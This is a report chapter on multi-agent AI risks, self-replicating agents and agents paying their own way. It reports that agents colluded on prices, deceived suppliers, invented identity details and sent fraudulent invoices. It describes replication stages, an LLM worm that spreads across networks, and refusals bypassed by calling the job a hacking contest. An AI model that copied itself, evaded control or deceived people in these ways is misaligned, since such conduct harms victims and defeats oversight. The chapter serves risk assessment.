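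The table adds two dangers that don't depend on any link between agents. Its examples come from Anthropic's experiments and from Zhang and colleagues, except for the last, which is hypothetical.

| Danger | Connection it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | A shared task or resource | Agents flooded a shared job queue with 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 |
| Conflict | Something that more than one agent can change | Three agents fought over one program |
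| Collusion | A view of what the others do | Competing sellers matched each other's prices to the penny |
| Self-spreading instructions | Agents that read each other's text | An instruction passed through five agents in a row |
| The same mistake by many agents | None; they only need the same model | 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a coding project the same name |
| Harm by a single agent | None to other agents, only to tools | An agent deletes its owner's files |

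Agents can coordinate through even a slight connection. In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still kept prices in line by reading a public list. A regulator's ban on messages between pricing agents would not have stopped this coordination.

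More communication doesn't reliably prevent miscoordination either. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that they could identify the right choice only by pooling what each knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

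Incidents outside the laboratory have also involved groups of agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three from the past year. OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anthropic agents coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. And a group of hackers divided a campaign among subagents to get around safeguards. The article concludes that "safety properties often fail to compose from individual agents to groups", the same problem that Zheng and colleagues' framework raised for reviewers who test agents one at a time. The hackers' campaign depended less on connections between agents than the other two incidents did, because people set the goal and could have carried the pieces between separate chats by hand, though more slowly.

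### Driverless cars

An AI system's mistakes are more serious when it controls a machine, because nobody can undo a collision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is probably the clearest large example of AI that acts in the physical world without a person approving each action. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). They provide more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A passenger requests each ride, but the car also drives itself to the next pick-up or back to its depot. According to Californian data, Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

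Waymo's own figures suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers. Over 270 million driverless miles through June, they were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers. But Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so the record may not describe the cars now on the road.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it on 11 November, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in every other market the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said that the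 construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It had already suspended the service once that year, after similar incidents in May.

Three cars with the same driving system made the same mistake on the same day, without needing to communicate. When Waymo later recalled its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals, the recall covered the whole fleet. Central control also made the response fast, because Waymo could withdraw permission to drive on freeways from every car at once. On 12 November the cars no longer had that permission, although they were as able to drive on freeways as they had been two days earlier. Nobody has equivalent control over the thousands of OpenClaw agents that people run on their own machines.

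The cars also depend on people during normal operation. In February, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is less than two minutes of staff time for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends an assistant a question and can accept or reject the answer. The assistants don't steer. Delay is probably one reason for this arrangement. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and a car going 65 miles an hour covers more than four metres in that time.

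Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in the Philippines, while a team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. Contractors clean the cars at the depots, and Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed one about what passengers leave behind. None of these people drives, so the cars are auto-actuating to a high degree, but without them the fleet would soon be dirty and partly stranded. Robots might one day take over this upkeep.

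## Can an AI system copy itself onto other computers?

Unlike an instruction that spreads between agents, an AI system that copies itself has to find another computer, get into it and install a model there. Since late 2024, agents have done much of this in laboratory tests when researchers told them to. But in each test the researchers supplied something that an agent would have to find for itself outside the laboratory, such as a password or computing power, so the success rates mean little without knowing how each test was set up.

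### The stages of replication

An agent that copies itself to another computer has to get through five stages:

1. Reach a machine. The agent finds a computer that it can connect to and that has suitable hardware.
2. Gain access. It becomes able to run programs there, by renting the machine, using a password or exploiting a security flaw.
3. Move the weights. It transfers the model file and the harness, or downloads them from a public site.
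4. Start inference. It installs the software that runs the model and checks that the model responds.
5. Pass on the task. It starts the new harness with instructions, so that the copy begins to work.

A replicator is an AI system that can complete all five stages and whose copies can do the same. If only the fifth stage fails, the result is an idle model on someone else's server.

An agent can move the weights only if it can get hold of them. If Ana's agent calls a company's model over the internet, it could copy its harness to a second server in seconds, but both harnesses would then depend on the same company, which could cut off both. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy the weights as well, so its copies don't need a company to keep providing access to the model.

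### Copying with access supplied

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made complete copies of themselves. They tested each model ten times. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in 90%, according to eWeek.

The team's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025 and covered 32 models. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself but did not tell it how. They supplied a general-purpose harness with a command line, and a target device with only basic software, so the agent had to work out what was missing and install it. A trial counted as a success if the copy's model and harness both ran on the target and responded to requests. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 systems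 could replicate themselves by this standard. Larger models succeeded more often. A model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) succeeded in 10% of its trials, and one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%.

These results conflicted with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tried their own models on parts of the same task and concluded that the risk was minimal. The Fudan team's models ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. The harness may explain some of the difference in results. Before each action, the Fudan team's harness made the model write down what it understood, what was missing and what it planned to do next. The companies had published few details of their harnesses.

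The main criticism of the Fudan work is that the copying was local and easy. As a safety measure, the team ran the tests in Docker containers, isolated environments that can share one physical computer, and it assumed in defining replication that the agent could already access the target. Under those conditions, replication means copying some files and starting two programs, which engineers have automated with ordinary scripts for decades. The agents were more flexible than a script, though. Some succeeded when the researchers removed software tools, restricted the network or left too little disk space, and some shut down other programs that were in the way. The study is therefore good evidence that open-weight models could already move weights and start inference in early 2025, but it did not seriously test whether they could find or break into a machine.

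RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in the same year, tests the components of replication separately. Its 20 task families cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of the system that holds them, setting up on new machines, and persisting there. The best result cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) is from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

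That score is less impressive than it looks, because it counts a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success on each independent try would solve the task within ten tries 52% of the time. An agent that had to complete a dozen such tasks in sequence, with one try at each, would almost never finish.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the Fudan study as weak evidence that current models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. It notes that neither study shows sustained replication through realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. The two results are compatible, since an agent may be able to install itself on an open machine but lack a skill it needs to reach the next one. Both results are also old, and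 Air and colleagues report that success in AISI's replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together in May 2026. In the main experiment, the agent ran in one container, which also held a set of model weights. Another container ran a small web application that had one planted security flaw and stored the login details for the machine. In the prompt, the researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in, find the login details and install a full copy of the model and harness, but they didn't identify the flaw. They let every command run without approval. An attempt succeeded if the new copy responded to requests, whether or not it went on to attack anything.

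The table shows the results for seven of the ten models, all against the same target.

| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
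| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The published percentages leave out refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. This is reasonable in a measure of capability because the Qwen models refused inconsistently, and a user could often get past a refusal by describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. But the percentages don't measure how often these models would comply with such a request.

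Of the models in the table, only the two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left a working Qwen model on a hacked machine, and that Qwen model would have had to do any further copying.

This also affects the most quoted result, a rise "from 6% to 81%" in a year. The figure compares Opus 4 with Opus 4.6 on one task against one target, with both models copying Qwen. Almost all of the improvement came in moving and starting a large model, which is ordinary work for a system administrator, rather than in hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but copied the weights in only eight and got the copy to respond in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, copied the weights in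 all 35 and got the copy to respond in 29.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually failed before the copying began. Air and colleagues had split the job so that one agent did the hacking and then started a second agent to do the copying. Of the 47 runs without a refusal, the model took control of the target in 30 but started the second agent in only 15. They attributed most of the later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text. They used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them for the task, so a better harness would probably raise the Qwen models' success rates.

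To test whether copies could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of a hacked machine after a successful run and started new runs from it, against a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9% of these runs, and in 6% of the runs that started from one of those new copies. Each rate is for a single step from a copy that already worked, so the chance of completing the whole sequence unaided was much lower.

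The researchers also ran a chain without saved states, using the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the agent on the Canadian machine one prompt and did not intervene again. It broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there, and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. Each break-in exploited a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This is the clearest demonstration so far of a replicator in the full sense, although the researchers had chosen the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target at the same address.

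Moving the weights was a modest obstacle. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In some runs, the agent instead downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a known flaw, so patched machines were safe from that attack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that uses a language model to look for a weakness in each machine it targets and to try another approach if an attack fails.

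The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm started on one attacking machine, with no information about the others, and its objective was to take over as many as it could. Each target had at least one planted weakness and no antivirus software or firewall. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. They counted a machine as infected if an independent copy of the worm had started there. They checked the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's logs, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code.

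The model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to their harness, which split each attack into phases, gave the model facts about known flaws when it needed them, and supplied ready-made tools for installing a copy. The copies also shared passwords and divided up the targets. A low score with a simple harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, which makes the 2025 results less reassuring.

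On average, the worm spread to 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. In every run, copies made further copies, reaching about five generations on average and seven at most. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training. With access to published advisories, the worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. It was slow for a worm, though, taking about five days to reach half the network.

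In these runs, however, the copies did not carry the model with them. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks, so they pooled the GPUs outside the networks, and every copy sent its requests for reasoning to that pool. They tested separately whether the worm could install a model on the five machines that were supposed to have GPUs. For this test, they gave the worm administrator passwords, so it did not have to hack the machines. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), it installed a working model and launched a copy of itself that used that model.

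Guan and colleagues call the threat "self-sustaining" because the worm runs on stolen computing power at no cost to the attacker. Their experiments support separate parts of this claim. The worm took over machines to run its harness by itself, but during the seven-day runs the researchers provided the computing power for its reasoning. If the separately measured rates for gaining control (44%) and then installing the model (69%) carried over, about 30% of attempts on a machine with a GPU would produce a copy that ran its own model. That is close to the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in Palisade's test.

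### What the success rates imply for a chain

A copy exists only if every stage succeeds, so the rates multiply. For the worm, Clark, in *Import AI 467*, used rounded rates of 80% for identifying a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of attempts therefore produce a new copy. The worm paper also reports that 44% of all attempts gain control. That figure already counts attempts that never identified the weakness as failures, so multiplying it by 80% as well would count those failures twice.

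The same rule applies to successive copies. If each hop succeeds 81% of the time, four hops in a row succeed 0.81⁴, or 43%, of the time. At 33% per hop, the figure is about 1%. These results assume that the agent gets one try at each hop, but it can usually try again after a failure. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of four hops in a row is that probability raised to the fourth power.

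| Chance of success per try | Four hops, one try each | Four hops, up to three tries each | Four hops, up to ten tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | 0.1% | 5% | 60% |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-5.4) | 1% | 24% | 93% |
| 37% (the worm) | 2% | 32% | 96% |
| 81% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The 81% row is hypothetical, because Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, not itself. A chain that began with Opus 4.6 would continue at Qwen's 19% rate, and with one try per hop it would complete four hops about 0.6% of the time (0.81 × 0.19³). The row shows what to expect from a future open-weight model that is as good at this task as Opus 4.6 and can copy its own weights. The rates are also uncertain. With only 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be from 65% to 90%, which would put the chance of completing four hops with one try each between 18% and 66%.

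The worm's results show how much retries matter. At 37% per attempt, five successful copies in a row would have a 0.7% chance, yet the worm averaged five generations. Each copy could attack many machines, and if one failed to break into a machine, another could try later with a different plan. As with the self-spreading instructions, a replicator can keep spreading even if some chains of copies end, as long as each copy produces more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. At a 37% success rate, three attempts per copy are enough.

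In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they accidentally included a file of the test network's administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread quickly. The researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which spread across the network again.

The formula overstates how much retries help because it treats the tries as independent. A model that doesn't know how to exploit a certain flaw may fail in the same way every time. The worm's spread slowed as more of the remaining machines were hard to break into, and after a week it had still missed more than a third of the network. On a real network, repeated failures would also give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

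The worm spread roughly linearly before it slowed, whereas its numbers would have risen exponentially if every copy had made further copies at a steady rate. One likely reason is that all the copies shared a fixed supply of GPUs, so a new copy added no reasoning capacity. A worm that installed its own model on stolen GPUs might spread at an accelerating rate, but only if it kept finding machines with GPUs.

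### Harder targets

All of these targets were deliberately weak. Palisade's web applications each had one simple flaw and no defences. They also stored login details for the whole machine, which Air and colleagues acknowledge is rare in real applications. On the worm's network, every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other one. A critic could reasonably say that the agents have only been shown to break into poorly protected computers.

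That reply was stronger before December 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself, and its design had passed a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and that its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

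The test had limits. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public version might refuse the same request. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out. In a real company, an intruder that worked for more than five hours might set off an alarm and lose its access. The result is strong evidence that a well-configured network is no longer enough to keep the best models out, but it gives little indication of how they would do against people actively defending the network.

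Success rates are lower but still substantial in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14–17% in the three lower categories.

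None of this involved replication, because the test covered only gaining access to Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have copied itself onto the network anyway, since its weights stay on OpenAI's servers. It would first have to steal them from OpenAI, which has strong reasons to guard them, and then find enough hardware to run a model of that size. It could instead install a weaker open-weight model, as Opus 4.6 did. So far, models have copied themselves only on easy targets, and the models that have shown they can break into hardened networks can't easily copy themselves.

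Open-weight models could close this gap. In 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and a later comparison showed a smaller lag. If a lag of 6 to 10 months held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model could solve it in the second half of 2027, or slightly earlier. But AISI cautioned that its comparison could not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. A model that did match them might also be too large for a single GPU, so it could spread to fewer machines.

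Finding those machines is the least tested stage. Guan and colleagues estimate that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them able to run the worm's model. The number that an attacker could reach and break into is unknown and presumably far smaller. Air and colleagues think that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. The worm partly avoided this problem by installing only its harness on small devices, which sent their requests to machines with GPUs, but these copies can't use the model if they lose the connection.

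A person could supply much of what the agents lacked, including a list of targets, a tuned harness and a few rented servers to start from. This is one reason the experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting alone. The experiments are also more relevant to that concern, because they measured how often agents succeeded when people told them to spread, not how often agents would try it unasked.

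An agent with money could rent a computer instead of finding a vulnerable one and breaking into it. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100 GPU, which rents for $1–2 an hour, and cloud companies give paying customers full access to the machines they rent.

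## Can an AI system pay its own way and keep itself in working order?

Renting a server is simpler than breaking into one, but somebody has to keep paying for it. When a prepaid balance runs out, the cloud company stops the machine and eventually deletes its disk. A copy of an AI system on a hacked server pays no rent, but it runs only until the owner notices the busy GPUs or reinstalls the operating system. A copy that can't keep getting computing time will therefore soon stop, even if it spread easily.

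In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents spread outside human control. METR considered four steps: earning an income, buying compute without a legal identity, growing to a large scale and avoiding shutdown. An agent needs an income to rent compute, and may have trouble spending that income without a legal identity. METR has since given the rogue replication threshold lower priority. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes one line of research covering both autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research, along with an effort to assess the risk of losing control of the most advanced models. One argument for the change is that an agent already running inside an AI company can do harm without earning an income.

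Companies have since given agents shops, bank accounts and paying customers, so there is now direct evidence on the first step.

### Running a simulated business

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, tests whether a model can run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and a machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. It pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it misses more than ten daily payments in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

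By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, and each of the top ten models had made at least 14 times its starting money. Even the best model fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculated a good strategy could earn. Inference is also a large expense for a business of this size. A run produces 60–100 million output tokens (short pieces of text). Figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) imply a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so the output alone would cost $3,000–5,000.

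Some of the simulated profit came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained, and GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier would probably stop delivering to a customer that behaved this way.

Stronger models don't always earn more. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a vending-machine test in November. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed small orders and so missed wholesale prices. Its score may therefore reflect its behaviour in a suspected test more than its ability to run a shop.

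### Selling to real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic later gave the agent customer-management software and opened more shops, including in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in this second phase. But its engineers kept changing the system throughout, so the agent did not achieve this improvement by itself.

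People also did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked one machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

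In late November 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested whether AI agents could start businesses from scratch. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five real businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. The agents chose what to sell, built websites and bought advertising. All 15 businesses lost money.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they brought in about 41 cents for each dollar they spent. Only 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, it would have made about $1,640 in sales, nearly enough to cover its costs, not counting inference. This supports Andon Labs' view that the models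 are getting close to profitability, though a calculation from 11 sales is very rough.

Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent so little. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Doing nothing would not earn an agent the money it needs to cover its own costs.

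Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, included the cost of inference. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They made no sales and used about $2,800 of inference. In an earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over an existing phone app and lost $447 in a day. Its cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably inference.

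| Test | Length | Sales | Loss | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Fable 5.2 businesses | 77 hours | $698 | $1,013, without inference | Cash, bank accounts, payment service, web hosting, inference |
| Five GPT-6.2 Astra businesses | 77 hours | $0 | $447, without inference | The same |
| Five Gemini 4 Neon businesses | 77 hours | $128 | $1,282, without inference | The same |
| Seven agents at Bottleneck Labs | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,160 | Cash, bank accounts, payment service, computers, inference |
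| GPT-5.6 Sol at Bottleneck Labs | 24 hours | $0 | $447 | Cash, a bank account, a computer, a finished app, inference |

Three days is a short time to start a business, and many human founders would also have lost money. Reports on longer trials with physical shops are mixed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described brisk trade only a few weeks after an agent called Mona took over a café in Stockholm, which is too early to show that the café can cover its rent and wages. Andon Labs had signed the lease. Slashdot reported that by September, visitors to Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco found no customers and heavy losses.

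### Freelance work

An agent could sell its labour instead of a product, which would avoid the cost of finding a product and advertising it. The Remote Labor Index measures how well agents do real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

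The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Few other measures relevant to self-support have risen as quickly.

But the projects in the index start after somebody has found the client and agreed on a price. An agent working for itself would have to do both, and then deal with the clients whose projects it failed. Some of those failures could look like fraud. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed.

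A high score on the index also doesn't mean that a model could work as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Both results can be true because a client may accept a drawing from someone they wouldn't hire permanently.

### Wallets and identity checks

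The agents in the business tests used bank accounts that a company had arranged for them. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids this step because it is essentially a pair of numerical keys, which any program can generate without showing identification. A harness that holds the private key can send payments, and no bank can close the account.

The best-known agent with a wallet is Truth Terminal, a language model that Andy Ayrey set up to post on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers sent it large amounts of a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted. This money, which led some headlines to call it the first AI millionaire, came from a gift and from speculation, and selling much of the joke currency at once would have driven down its price. Ayrey managed the wallet and reviewed the posts.

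Automaton, a 2026 project, is meant to let agents pay for their own servers. An agent that can make payments still needs customers. Public blockchains make claims about an agent's earnings easier to check, because anyone can add up what a wallet has received. But they don't show whether a payment came from a customer or from the project's backers, which can determine whether the agent is paying its own way. In Bottleneck Labs' test of seven agents, the only money received was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

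An agent with a wallet must still pass identity checks at many cloud companies and payment services. RepliBench found in 2025 that models could set up rented machines but struggled with these checks. More recent models differ in how willing they are to lie. In Andon Labs' business test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Faisal reports that Astra would not agree to websites' terms for the businesses it ran and asked for a person's help 21 times. For Fable 5.2 and Astra, part of the barrier was therefore unwillingness, which a developer or someone who stole the weights could change by further training. An agent could also pay a person to open an account.

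### What it takes to break even

Suppose an agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server with eight A100 GPUs. At $1–2 per GPU per hour, the server costs $8–16 an hour. Newer chips would cost more. At $12 an hour, the agent must earn $288 a day, after advertising, fees and refunds, to keep running.

If it earns more, it can save for a second server. Let *r* be its hourly income before rent, *c* the hourly rent, and *S* the money it needs to start a copy. It can then afford a copy after *T* hours:

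*T* = *S* / (*r* − *c*)

If every copy earns as much as the first and reinvests all its profit, the number of copies doubles every *T* hours. The table assumes that the first agent starts with one week's rent ($2,016) and that each new copy needs the same amount.

| Income per hour before rent | Profit per hour | What happens | Time to reach 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$2 | The money runs out after 42 days | Never |
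| $12 | $0 | The agent survives but can't pay for a copy | Never |
| $13 | $1 | Copies double every 84 days | 2.3 years |
| $18 | $6 | Copies double every 14 days | 140 days |
| $24 | $12 | Copies double every 7 days | 70 days |

A small increase in income would be enough to turn an agent that is slowly failing into a population that grows exponentially, so one unprofitable test is only limited reassurance when models are improving quickly. But growth at a constant rate would require a constant supply of new customers. At $18 an hour each, 1,024 copies would have to earn about $442,000 a day in total while competing with each other for the same work. GPU owners might also become more careful about whom they rent to. An agent could plausibly support itself and a few copies without ever controlling more than a tiny share of the world's computing power.

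Each of Fable 5.2's businesses lost money, taking in about $1.81 an hour and spending about $4.44. That left it nearly $15 an hour short of what the example server requires.

Freelance work looks more promising. The median project in the Remote Labor Index paid $200 and took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. The agent would need about 1.4 such payments a day. At a 41.3% success rate, it would have to attempt three or four projects a day, compared with 58 at the October 2025 rate of 2.5%. But this assumes that the agent finds clients at no cost and has an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.2.

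The agent could instead pay Anthropic for Fable 5.2's output, although Anthropic could then cut it off. Each attempt would bring in $83 on average (41.3% of $200). The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of inference per project for the earlier Fable 5 and up to $50 for the other models. If the agent spent $150 on each attempt, it would lose $67 each time. If it spent $50, it would make $33.

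Crime could make it easier for an AI system to cover its costs. In Bottleneck Labs' test, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. If the recipients had paid a tenth of that sum, the agent would have made about $17 an hour over the 72 hours, more than the example server costs. The researchers stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices. If they had not, complaints would probably have led the payment company to freeze the agent's account.

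### Keeping the software running

An agent with enough money can still stop working because of an ordinary fault. As long as it pays for its servers, the cloud company takes care of broken hardware, but the agent has to maintain its own software, memory and accounts. There is little evidence on how long it could do so. The business tests with the least human help lasted one to three days, and the shops that ran for months had help from engineers and staff.

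Crashes are the easiest problem. Most server operating systems include a supervisor, a program that can restart the harness whenever it stops. The harness then reloads its notes and continues. It is harder to work out what happened just before the crash. If the harness fails after paying a supplier but before recording the payment, the agent may pay twice. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique label, which the harness saves before sending it with the payment. The payment service ignores any second request with the same label. Current coding agents should be able to write this safeguard if they anticipate the problem.

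Memory is harder to maintain over several weeks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to summarise or drop older material. If each summary has a 99% chance of preserving a particular fact and the harness makes four summaries a day, the chance that the fact survives 30 days is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Saving the fact in a separate file solves this only if the agent later opens the file.

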